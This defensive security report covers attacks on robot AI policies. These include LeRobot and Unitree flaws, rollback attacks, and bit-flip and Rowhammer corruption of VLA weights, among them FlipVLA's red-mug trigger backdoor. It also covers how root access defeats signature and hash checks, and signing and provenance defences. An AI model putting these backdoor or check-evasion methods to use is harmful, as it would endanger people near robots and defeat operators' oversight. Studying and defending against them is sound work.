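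Other files in the package can still be dangerous. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-4372, in a widely used library for running language and vision models. An attacker could hide code in a model's configuration file, and the library would run it while loading the model, even if the user had turned on the recommended protection. The flaw affected only computers that also had the add-on package kernels, and version 5.3.0 of the library fixes it.

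This flaw could have affected robots. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, lists Transformers among the software needed to run the π0 family of VLA models in LeRobot. A robot maker that accepted only safetensors weights could still have lost control of its computer through a settings file.

### The LeRobot policy server

Trossen Robotics recommends running slow VLA policies on a separate policy server, so the robot stays responsive while the server computes the next actions. According to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, LeRobot's policy server starts with no policy loaded. A client program on the robot's side connects to the server and tells it which policy to load.

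CVE-2026-25874 is a flaw in how the two programs communicate. According to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1 use pickle to read messages that arrive over the network. The connection is unencrypted, and neither program authenticates the other. Anyone who can reach the server can therefore send a message that runs commands on it. The client has the same flaw, so an attacker who controls the server may be able to take over the robot's computer as well.

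An attacker who controls the server also controls what the robot does. They could load a different policy, edit the weights in memory, or change only the actions just before the server sends them. If they changed only the actions, every policy file would still match its approved hash. The robot receives only a list of numbers, which don't show which policy produced them.

Replacing pickle with a safer format would stop messages from running code, but an attacker could probably still connect normally and ask the server to load a different policy, because the server accepts any client and lets it choose the policy. The server would have to check who is connecting to prevent this.

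The default example in Hugging Face's guide runs both programs on one machine and accepts connections only from that machine, so it is safer than the flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 might suggest. A team is exposed when it moves the server to another computer, which it has good reason to do if its policy is large and its robot's onboard computer is small.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher known as chenpinji told the LeRobot team about the problem in December 2025. The team acknowledged it in January and said this part of the code needed to be almost completely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a tool for research and prototyping, so deployment security had not been a strong focus. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published details in April 2026, after confirming it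 on version 0.4.3. He also noted that LeRobot's code contained comments that set an automated security checker to ignore the dangerous lines.

It is still unclear whether version 0.6.0 fixes the flaw. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* describes a fix as planned for that version, which Hugging Face released on 7 July 2026. The announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions hundreds of bug fixes but does not mention one for this flaw. The flaw's entry in OSV (2026), an open database of software flaws, changed on 16 July and still named no fixed version. It lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version, but that may only mean nobody had assessed the next one.

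A team that uses LeRobot 0.6.0 should therefore inspect the code that reads network messages, or keep the server on a network that untrusted devices can't reach. Some teams will stay on a vulnerable version because Hugging Face tells users who need GR00T N1.5, an older NVIDIA model that 0.6.0 no longer supports, to keep LeRobot at 0.5.1.

### Encryption and a checksum in Unitree's updates

Many commercial robots receive new software as a single update package from the manufacturer. *CVE-2026-1442*, published by the security group AHA! in February 2026, describes a flaw in the packages for Unitree's robots. Andreas Makris, the researcher who found it, showed that anyone who studies the software can produce a package that a robot will accept as genuine. The flaw appears to affect all of Unitree's current models.

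Unitree encrypts its update packages with a symmetric method, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Every robot needs that key to open an update, so its software contains the information needed to derive the key. Anyone who extracts this information can decrypt a genuine package, change it and encrypt it again. Successful decryption therefore shows only that whoever made the package had the key.

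The packages also contain an MD5 checksum, a short hash of the contents that can reveal accidental damage, such as corruption during download. An attacker who alters the contents can simply replace the checksum with a new one, because calculating an MD5 hash requires no secret. MD5 has well-known weaknesses, but a modern hash used in the same way would have the same problem.

With digital signatures, each robot would store only the public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. An attacker who copied everything on a robot still could not sign an altered package. AHA! suggests this kind of check as a defence. The check works only if the robot refuses packages without a valid signature and the manufacturer keeps the private key secret.

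The flaw leaves the robot unable to recognise a forged update, so someone who installed an altered package could overwrite its entire operating system and any policy stored with it. AHA! warns that this could permanently disable the robot or add hidden access that survives later updates. But the group also says that, when it published the flaw, there was no publicly documented way to insert such a package without the owner's knowledge. The flaw's severity score of 7.8 assumes the attacker has local access and a user takes some action.

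Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes earlier tests on a Unitree G1 by the security company Alias Robotics. The researchers installed an AI hacking tool on the robot, and the tool found ways to manipulate the update system and prepared attacks. The researchers didn't run the attacks, for ethical reasons, so the tests make it more plausible that an attacker could deliver a substituted policy through an update, but they don't demonstrate it.

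AHA! published the flaw without first telling Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. It also released software that exploits the flaw, so a method for forging packages was public before Unitree had a chance to prepare a fix.

### When the attacker controls the operating system

In September 2025 Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth connection that Unitree's robots use for Wi-Fi set-up. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, and an attacker within Bluetooth range could make their software run part of a set-up message as a command. This could give the attacker root access, or full control of the operating system.

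The published demonstration only rebooted a robot. Makris says an attacker could also add a malicious program to the robot's start-up routine, steal data and block new firmware without the user noticing. An infected robot could then attack others within Bluetooth range.

Root access would let an attacker defeat a signature check on the policy if the robot's operating system performed it. Normally, the operating system runs a program that verifies the policy file's signature, then loads the policy if the signature is valid. The attacker can change this program to accept every file, or replace the stored public key with their own. They can also give the approved file to the checking program and a different file to the program that runs the policy.

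Remote checks have the same problem. If a fleet manager asks each robot for its policy's hash, a compromised robot can return the approved hash while running something else. Signing the approved file doesn't prevent this, because the attacker controls the software that uses it. The fleet manager needs evidence from hardware that the operating system cannot alter, which attestation is meant to provide.

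An attacker with root access can often send commands to the motors directly, so may not need to replace the policy. But an altered policy could remain on the disk after an update fixes the original flaw, provided the update doesn't overwrite that file. It could also work normally until a trigger appears, so the owner would have little reason to inspect it. Neither UniPwn's discoverers nor Alias Robotics tested these possibilities.

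Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Nearly a year later, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new ways to gain root access, this time on the G1 EDU. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), both reach the robot's Locomotion PC, and one begins over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth attack relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any valid account without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, before Laflamme published his work.

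The Locomotion PC controls the robot's movement, so it is a likely place for a walking policy. Laflamme showed that he could run code there and that the attack could spread between two robots in one room, but he did not report replacing a policy.

### Older versions with valid signatures

A signature normally remains valid after the manufacturer releases a newer version. An attacker can save an old release and install it later, and it will pass the robot's signature check because the file is unchanged. This is called a rollback attack, and it doesn't require the private key.

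The G1 EDU shows why an attacker might want to reinstall old firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Laflamme's attack worked on firmware up to 1.5.2. Laflamme says Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026. It reportedly blocks the attack, although he hasn't tested it. If a robot accepted every genuine release, someone able to install updates could reinstall 1.5.2 and restore the flaws. The cloud service's new ownership check would still stop most attackers from using the Bluetooth route, but not one who had already obtained the robot's key. Nobody has reported such a rollback on a G1.

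Policies create a similar risk even when their software has no security flaw. If a manufacturer withdraws a policy because it sometimes moves an arm too fast near people, the policy still has a valid signature, and an attacker could install it to bring back the dangerous behaviour. The same would be true of a policy trained in a simulator later found to contain Daze.

An attacker could also roll back only part of a release. If the manufacturer signs the weights and the normalisation statistics separately, a robot might accept new weights with old statistics because both signatures are valid. This untested combination could scale every movement wrongly. A single signature over the complete list of files and their hashes prevents such mixing.

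The robot needs a protected record of the oldest version it may accept to stop a full rollback. Operators sometimes need to return to an earlier policy when a new one performs badly, and a strict ban on older versions would prevent this. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which old versions remain safe and withdraw approval from the rest.

### Disclosed flaws and confirmed attacks

In most of these cases, researchers demonstrated flaws on their own equipment. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real attack that began with a malicious dataset, but the company found no altered models. No known public report confirms that anyone has swapped the policy of a robot in the field.

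Official records describe the robot flaws similarly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classed exploitation of the LeRobot flaw as proof of concept in the flaw's CVE record (MITRE, 2026), meaning that a working demonstration existed but the agency had no evidence of active attacks. The rating dates from 24 April 2026, one day after the record appeared, so it gives little information about the months since. GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025) lists the same status for UniPwn's main flaw.

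Attackers may have easier ways to misuse a robot than tampering with its policy. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a quadruped that armed forces use. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could view its camera feeds and steer it without logging in. Someone who can already steer a robot gains little from preparing a replacement policy, unless they want the behaviour to stay hidden or to continue after they disconnect.

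Known security flaws in robots often remain exploitable for a long time. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255, or about 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent of the records for AI software. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes, as could be true of LeRobot.

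The lack of confirmed policy swaps is also limited evidence that none have occurred, because a swap can look like an ordinary fault and few owners would think to compare the robot's files with the approved release. To confirm a swap, an investigator would need both a trustworthy record of the approved hashes and a copy of the robot's disk made before anyone reinstalled the software.

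## Weights corrupted in memory after loading

A robot acts on the copy of its weights in memory, while a hash or signature check covers only the file on disk. If a bit in memory changes after loading, the robot keeps running with a wrong weight, and the file still passes every check. A restart loads the correct weights again, so an owner who reboots a misbehaving robot before inspecting it will probably find nothing wrong.

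Bits in memory sometimes flip by accident, because of radiation or a failing chip. An attacker can also flip them with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that accesses some rows of a chip rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until bits there change. The program doesn't need permission to write to those rows.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

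Many quantised policies use a format called INT8, which stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127. The software multiplies that number by a scale to recover the weight. With a scale of 0.01, flipping the first bit of a stored 5 has this effect:

00000101 = 5, so the weight is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05

10000101 = −123, so the weight is −123 × 0.01 = −1.23

The first bit, called the sign bit, counts for −128, so flipping it turns 5 into 5 − 128 = −123. Flipping the last bit would only turn 5 into 4 and the weight into 0.04.

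A quantiser usually sets the scale so that the largest weight in a group is stored as 127 or −127, which here means 1.27 or −1.27. The corrupted weight is therefore almost as large in magnitude as the largest weight in its group, but no flip can take it beyond −1.28. A flip can cause a much larger error in the 16-bit formats that unquantised policies use. In BF16, a common one, flipping the most significant exponent bit turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

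### Three chosen flips and 300 random ones

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how many bit flips in INT8 weights make a VLA model fail. Their August study assumes an attacker who has a copy of the finished policy and can work out which bits matter most. Each row of the table compares these targeted flips with random ones.

| Policy and simulated test | Success with no flips | Success after chosen flips | Success after random flips |
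|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 88.0% | 0% (3 flips) | 80.0% (300 flips) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 80.0% | 0% (5 flips) | not reported |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 83.3% | 0% (2 flips) | not reported |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 50.0% | 0% (1 flip) | not reported |
| OpenVLA base model, SimplerEnv "move near" | 58.3% | 0% (10 flips) | 41.7% (300 flips) |
| π0, LIBERO-Spatial | 70.0% | 0% (about 100 flips) | about 70% (300 flips) |
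| π0, LIBERO-Object | 86.7% | 3.3% (100 flips) | 70.0% (100 flips) |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 93.3% | 0% (300 flips) | 96.7% (300 flips) |

The first result comes from 50 trials and most of the others from 30, so where the observed success rate is 0 per cent, the true rate could be as high as about 7 per cent for 50 trials or 12 per cent for 30. The fall from 88 to 80 per cent after 300 random flips is probably due to chance, because five repeats with different random flips averaged 90 per cent.

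A model with 7 billion INT8 weights has 56 billion bits, and most of them hardly affect the robot. The sensitive weights are concentrated in a few layers that strongly influence the action. In OpenVLA, all three flips were in one early layer of the language model, where an error passes through every later layer. In π0, most of the flips were in the last layer of the part that generates actions. OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous movements, failed after a single flip in its action head.

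Three flips changed each OpenVLA command by an average of 0.105, more than half this policy's typical action size of 0.169. Gao and colleagues call this change "modest" and attribute the failures to errors that build up over roughly 200 steps. Errors do build up, since each wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, but the average error in a single command was already large.

The attack can also target one part of the robot. On recorded observations, three bit flips reversed OpenVLA's gripper command in 99 per cent of steps and left the arm's movement almost unchanged. A robot with this fault would open its gripper when it should hold on, but the researchers didn't test this version on whole tasks.

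### Why flow-matching policies needed more flips

Flow-matching policies such as π0 and π0.5 needed about 100 to 300 chosen bit flips, compared with one to five for OpenVLA on LIBERO. This is probably partly because they refine each action from random noise over several passes (ten in π0). These passes tend to pull different starting points towards similar actions, which may shrink some errors. When Gao and colleagues slightly changed the starting noise, the final action changed by only 16 to 38 per cent as much in π0 and 4 to 22 per cent as much in π0.5.

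Corrupted weights are harder to recover from than a change in the starting noise, because they add a new error in every pass, and an error added near the end has little time to shrink. An appendix to the study gives a formula for the largest share of the error that could remain if errors shrank at a steady rate μ throughout:

share remaining = (1 − e^(−μ)) ÷ μ

The strongest shrinkage measured, to 4 per cent, corresponds to a μ of about 3.2, so the share remaining is 0.96 ÷ 3.2 = 0.3. On this rough calculation, shrinkage would make an attacker use about three times as many flips, but the flow-matching policies needed at least 20 times as many as OpenVLA did on LIBERO. Other differences between the models, such as the separate network that π0 uses to generate actions, may explain the rest of the gap. Gao and colleagues did not establish the cause or confirm that errors shrink steadily, as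 the formula assumes.

The number of flips needed also depends on how well the attacker chooses which bits to flip. With an earlier way of ranking the bits, π0 failed only after about 1,000 flips. A better method could bring the number below 100, so a robot maker shouldn't treat 100 flips as a safety margin.

### The test on a real arm

Gao and colleagues also tested a π0.5 policy on a real six-jointed arm that had to put a block in a bowl. A collaborator edited the policy's weights in software to the values that 100 chosen flips would have produced. With these weights, the arm succeeded in 0 of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 with the original weights and 16 of 20 after 100 random flips.

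This shows that the damage also occurs outside simulation. It is weaker evidence that an attacker must choose each bit carefully. The attack changed 100 weights, 99 of them in the layer that outputs the action, and 96 of the flips hit the sign bit. The random flips were scattered over the whole model and all eight bit positions. Random sign-bit flips confined to the output layer might have done just as much harm, but the researchers did not test this.

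### FlipVLA and the red mug

Operators will soon withdraw a robot that fails every task, so an attacker may prefer a fault that appears only with a trigger. Gao and colleagues tried to create such a fault, but with 10 to 30 bit flips their policy failed in ordinary scenes too. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in simulation with 68 flips and no retraining.

The attack uses visual features that the model already has. Sixty flips make one internal signal strong when the camera shows the trigger (a red mug in the main tests) and weak otherwise. Eight more flips amplify the signal enough to disrupt the robot's actions. The table shows task success before and after the flips. Attack success is calculated with the same formula as in *BadVLA*.

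| Model and LIBERO suite | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.6% → 98.0% | 97.2% → 9.9% | 90.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 96.2% → 96.0% | 90.0% → 1.0% | 98.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 99.5% → 98.5% | 96.6% → 0% | 99.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 95.0% → 94.5% | 75.5% → 2.0% | 96.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 96.5% → 97.0% | 95.0% → 7.5% | 92.6% |
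| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 98.0% → 96.5% | 88.5% → 5.0% | 92.9% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 98.5% → 99.0% | 97.0% → 0% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 90.0% → 91.0% | 77.5% → 5.5% | 93.9% |

Without the trigger, success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points and rose slightly in half of the cases, differences too small for ordinary testing to reveal. GR00T N1.7 uses a flow-matching action generator, so this type of policy is not immune, although the attack alters the part that feeds the generator, not the generator itself.

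The fault is fairly specific to the red mug. OpenVLA-OFT completed at least 92 per cent of tasks with green, blue or yellow mugs in the scene, and at least 81 per cent with other red objects. Orange mugs sometimes set off the fault, and success fell as low as 65 per cent, so a tester who used one might notice a problem. Like *BadVLA*, FlipVLA makes the task fail but does not let the attacker control what the robot does instead.

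Zhao and colleagues also flipped 68 random bits for comparison, and the robot failed every task, with or without the mug. In Gao and colleagues' tests, 300 random flips in INT8 weights had little effect. The number format probably explains the difference, since FlipVLA alters BF16 weights, where a single flip can make a value enormous. Gao and colleagues also found that ten or more random flips in BF16 weights made the policy's output invalid. Quantising to INT8 therefore largely protects a robot from accidental flips, but does little against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

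### What attackers have achieved on real memory

Both studies changed bits in software. Neither used Rowhammer on a computer running a VLA model, and Gao and colleagues state that they don't claim an attacker could deliver 100 to 300 chosen flips.

However, Rowhammer has physically corrupted other neural networks. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. The researchers found eight bits they could flip in four banks (sections of memory) of an RTX A6000. Flipping one of those bits cut the accuracy of an image classifier with 16-bit weights from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. They moved the model in memory up to 50 times and reported the largest drop in accuracy. This trial and error can work because a great many 16-bit weights are vulnerable to a flip in the exponent.

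Eight flips in four banks works out to about 16 per gigabyte. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) induced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card and 377,552 on an RTX A5000. Physical attacks can now produce far more flips than either VLA study needed.

Flipping the right bits is difficult because even on the A5000, only about one bit in 21,000 flipped. To change three particular bits of a policy, an attacker would have to get all three stored in memory cells that flip in the right direction. Many other combinations of flips may also be damaging, but nobody has shown how often an attacker could produce one.

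The published version of FlipVLA requires bit flips well beyond what anyone has demonstrated on real memory. Its eight amplifying flips are all in a single 16-bit weight. Lin and colleagues tested four cards and found 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three, and they report nothing larger. In OpenVLA-OFT, the other 60 flips fall among 8,705 numbers, which take up about 17 kB. At the A5000's rate, that much memory would contain six or seven bits that flip. Attackers might still find a version that needs fewer flips or spreads them out. With 30 flips in place of the 60, FlipVLA still cut success with the trigger to below 10 per cent.

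Rowhammer also requires the attacker to run a program on the machine that holds the weights. On a robot that runs only its maker's software, the attacker would have to break in first, and could then often replace the policy directly. A policy server that shares its graphics card among several users is more exposed. But Lin and colleagues showed that an attacker can use bit flips to gain full control of the computer, which is a simpler way to change a policy than finding sensitive weights to flip.

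There is little evidence on robots' onboard computers. Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other NVIDIA cards, including newer ones, and did not report testing a Jetson, the NVIDIA module used in many robots. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) reports an average of 1,024 flips over five runs of more than 20 hours each on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The flips appeared in evenly spaced blocks of rows, and 1,024 is a power of two. This regularity could come from the chip's layout or a measurement error, so the result needs confirmation.

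Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, used physical faults to make a real robot arm move dangerously while its stored weights were intact.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. Most ECC memory can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but cannot reliably detect three. ECC would have stopped the attack in *GPUHammer*, which produced only single-bit flips. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. It is often off by default.

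Lin and colleagues showed that ECC is no longer enough on that card. With ECC on, their attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. If the card were running a robot's policy, the robot would stop receiving new actions, perhaps with an arm halfway through a movement, and would need a safe way to stop by itself. They also found one triple bit flip that ECC failed to report, and the attacker still gained full control of the computer.

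NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, the company recommends enabling ECC but not relying on it alone. It also advises operators to watch for corrected errors and unexpected resets, restrict which parts of main memory the graphics card can reach, and review who shares the card. A sudden rise in corrected errors would be a useful warning, although Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

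A robot's computer may not support ECC. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, the industrial version of the AGX Orin is the only Orin module that does. NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* presents ECC as a requirement for harsh environments, where accidental errors are the main concern. Support is better in the newer Thor generation. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Series Modules Datasheet* added ECC for the T5000 module's memory in September 2025.

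NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)* describes how the related IGX Thor computer responds to memory errors. The computer repairs single flips, and its firmware is designed to keep scanning the memory for new ones. After a double flip, the computer resets and then stops using the affected part of the memory. One mode reserves a sixteenth of the memory for check bits. Resetting is safer than acting on corrupted weights, but a walking robot could fall while its computer restarts.

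ECC also cannot detect new weights that an attacker with control of the operating system writes into memory, because the hardware calculates new check bits for whatever a program writes. Catching this would require repeatedly comparing the loaded weights with the approved ones while the robot runs.

### Protecting the most sensitive weights

If damage is concentrated in a few layers, a maker could guard those layers more closely, for instance with frequent checksums. Gao and colleagues tested this idea by barring the attacker from some of OpenVLA's weights and letting it choose the best bit flips among the others.

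Protecting one early layer, which held 3.1 per cent of the weights, greatly reduced the damage from flips in simulation. The policy succeeded 90 per cent of the time with no flips, and three chosen flips reduced this to zero when no weights were protected. With the layer protected, the policy succeeded 80 per cent of the time after three chosen flips, 83 per cent after ten and 60 per cent after 100. Protecting a random 3.0 per cent of the weights left only 10 per cent success after three flips, so the benefit depended on the choice of layer.

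A separate test measured changes in OpenVLA-OFT's actions without running whole tasks. Protecting only the action head didn't help, because the attacker switched to the early layer and still needed just three flips. When both were protected, which covered 5.3 per cent of the weights, the attacker needed 100 flips. Protecting the first six layers instead, about a fifth of the weights, gave no further improvement.

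The researchers assumed perfect protection without building a mechanism to provide it. A real checksum takes time to compute, and the robot may act on corrupted weights between checks. Still, protecting only the sensitive weights could save considerable memory. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of a 7-billion-weight INT8 model would take about 0.9 GB. At the same rate, the sensitive 3.1 per cent would need about 27 MB.

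Selective protection did not work for π0. Gao and colleagues protected 14 per cent of the weights in the network that generates its actions, but the attacker found enough sensitive bits elsewhere for the attack to succeed. A maker that uses a flow-matching policy like π0 would have to protect much more of the model, and probably all of it. So would any maker that hasn't tested which layers of its policy are sensitive, because the critical layers differed between models.

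## Signing a policy and checking it before it loads

Protecting the weights in memory does little good if the robot loaded the wrong files. A manufacturer can block most substitutions between its release computer and the robot's disk by signing a complete list of the policy's files and having the robot check that list before it loads anything. The cryptography is well understood, but it is harder to decide what belongs on the list, who may sign it and what the robot should do when a check fails.

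### From release to loading

A release starts with a folder containing the approved artefact. For a VLA model, the folder holds the weights or compiled engine, the configuration, the normalisation statistics, the preprocessor and postprocessor files, the tokenizer (which splits instructions into pieces the network can read), and any adapter or soft prompt. The release program hashes each file and writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest. For a robot, the manifest should also give the policy's version number, the robot models and chips the policy is for, and settings such as the control frequency.

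*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over the whole manifest, because separate signatures complicate checking and can let the files become inconsistent with each other. The release program puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and signs it with the manufacturer's private key.

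The files, manifest and signature can then travel over an untrusted network. An attacker who changes a file also has to change its hash in the manifest, which invalidates the signature.

On the robot, the loading program should do the following:

1. Copy everything into a folder that no other program can write to.
2. Verify the manifest's signature with a public key already stored on the robot.
3. Refuse the policy if its version is older than the oldest one still allowed.
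4. Confirm that the manifest names this robot model, chip and software version.
5. Hash every file and compare the results with the manifest. Refuse the policy if a hash differs, a file is missing, or the folder contains a file that the manifest does not list.
6. Load the policy from the copy it has just checked.

If any check fails, the robot should keep its previous approved policy or stay safely parked, and record which check failed. It should run the checks before it starts moving, because a robot that finds a bad file while walking has no good way to reject it.

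Hashing the 14 GB of weights in the π0 package would take 14 seconds at one gigabyte per second. CoSAI suggests hashing the files in parallel, and hashing very large files in portions.

### Matching weights and the wrong normalisation file

Suppose a technician repairs a robot arm and copies in the normalisation file from a different arm. The loading program then finds the following (the hashes are invented and shortened):

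| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8c1f… | 8c1f… | Match |
| Configuration | 27d0… | 27d0… | Match |
| Normalisation statistics | e94b… | 51a6… | Mismatch |

The manifest's signature is valid and the weights are the approved ones, but the program should still refuse to load the policy. Suppose that, for one direction of movement, the approved statistics run from −10 to 10 mm and the copied ones from −20 to 30 mm. If the network outputs 0.75, the arm receives one of these commands:

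approved file: −10 + 0.75 × 20 = 5 mm

copied file: −20 + 0.75 × 50 = 17.5 mm

A program that checked only the weights would send the second command. Thistle, which makes update software for small devices, publishes sample code that checks one model file against its signature before loading it. A robot maker that used this code only for the weights would not detect the wrong statistics.

The loading program should refuse any mismatch in the statistics, because Tai's replays suggest that tolerating even small differences would be unsafe. He measured how far each wrong set of statistics moved the robot's actions on average. With a shift of 0.151, 8 of 28 successes remained on LIBERO-Goal, while with a slightly smaller shift of 0.147, none of 28 remained on LIBERO-Object. The measurement can still help an engineer diagnose a mismatch.

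The robot can use the wrong statistics even when every hash matches, because one file may hold statistics for several datasets and some VLA software lets the person starting the policy choose which set to use. The loading program should read that choice from the signed manifest instead.

An attacker can also exploit unsigned settings. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the output of language and vision-language models by changing only the configuration data and the small programs around the models, not the weights.

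### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard format for signed manifests called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that the signature covers a list of all the files in a model and their hashes. The signature is in a separate file next to the model, so existing software can still load the model. OMS accepts any type of file, so a robot maker can also sign normalisation statistics and settings such as the control frequency, as long as the settings are saved in a file in the same folder.

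A publisher can sign a policy with an ordinary private key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the service works. The training program proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a login system that many websites use. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, then records the signature and certificate in a public log. The publisher ships the certificate with proof of the log entry. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

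Sigstore leaves the publisher with no long-lived key to protect, which is why Google recommends it as the default. But anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate, so a valid signature could come from a stranger. The robot must be configured in advance to accept only the expected identity.

The log only makes signatures public. It does not stop a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name, although Sigstore's announcement suggests it does, so the company still has to watch for entries it did not expect. A dishonest publisher could also sign two models, log both and send them to different customers, and both would pass verification. The log therefore does not guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google writes that it does.

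### NVIDIA's catalogue and CoSAI's guidance

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. To check one, a user installs the verification tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs a command.

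In NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same catalogue service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the replacement model would pass the check. A robot maker should therefore obtain the certificate once, confirm through a separate channel that it is genuine, and install it on its robots.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and release. A second signature at publication is also useful, because it shows that the company approved the release.

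CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. At the first, a company signs its model files. At the second, it links each model's signature to those of the models it came from. At the third, the company also signs statements about how it made and tested the model, and software enforces rules based on those statements. A robot at this level could refuse to load any policy without a signed test result.

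A signature on a test result identifies who vouches for the score but does not prove that the score is true. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting any who make false claims. With a robot, users may discover a false claim only after an accident.

### Signing without verification

There is no known published count from 2026 of how often people verify model signatures, in robotics or elsewhere. The evidence suggests that signing is spreading faster than verification. NVIDIA, for example, signs automatically but leaves verification to the user. OpenSSF describes a prototype for the model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This should produce many more signatures, but they won't protect a robot unless its own software checks them.

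*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that providing dedicated tools improved their quality. By the same logic, a robotics library that refused unsigned policies by default would probably do more to increase signing than a guide recommending verification.

Thistle offers integration guides for six edge-AI tools, most of which are for image recognition and general-purpose model loading. None covers a robot-policy library such as LeRobot, so a robotics team would have to adapt the code on its own.

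### Provenance records and bills of materials

A manifest lists a release's files but not how they were made, so the manufacturer also needs a provenance record. SLSA, a set of guidelines for securing software supply chains, defines a record with fields for the inputs to a build, the system that ran it and the files it produced. For a robot policy, the inputs would include the base model, the demonstrations, the training code and the exact simulator build. Signing can also cover the training data. *Sentry* (2025) proposes a system for authenticating both datasets and models.

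A bill of materials lists the components in a product, such as software libraries and their versions. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats, and CycloneDX has a version for machine learning. After LeRobot's network flaw was disclosed, a company with a bill of materials for each robot could have searched for LeRobot 0.5.1 and found the affected machines within minutes.

Neither kind of record can show that a listed component is safe, and a dishonest builder can leave one out.

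### Linking the tested checkpoint to the converted file

If the manufacturer signs a derivation record for each conversion, the records form a chain, in which the output of one step is the input to the next (hashes again invented):

export: checkpoint 3a7e… → ONNX file b052…

quantisation: ONNX file b052… + calibration data 6d18… → quantised file f3c9…

compilation: quantised file f3c9… → engine 0e74…

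The robot needs to check only the engine's hash, while an investigator can follow the records back to the checkpoint. But whoever controls the conversion machine could replace the engine and sign a false record for it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature on a quantised file shows who released it, not that it came from the stated source. To establish the source, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

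Liu and Tsai studied how often this is possible for language models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. They examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories. None recorded the compiler, the type of processor or a compiler setting that affects rounding, and only 19 named the version of the conversion software.

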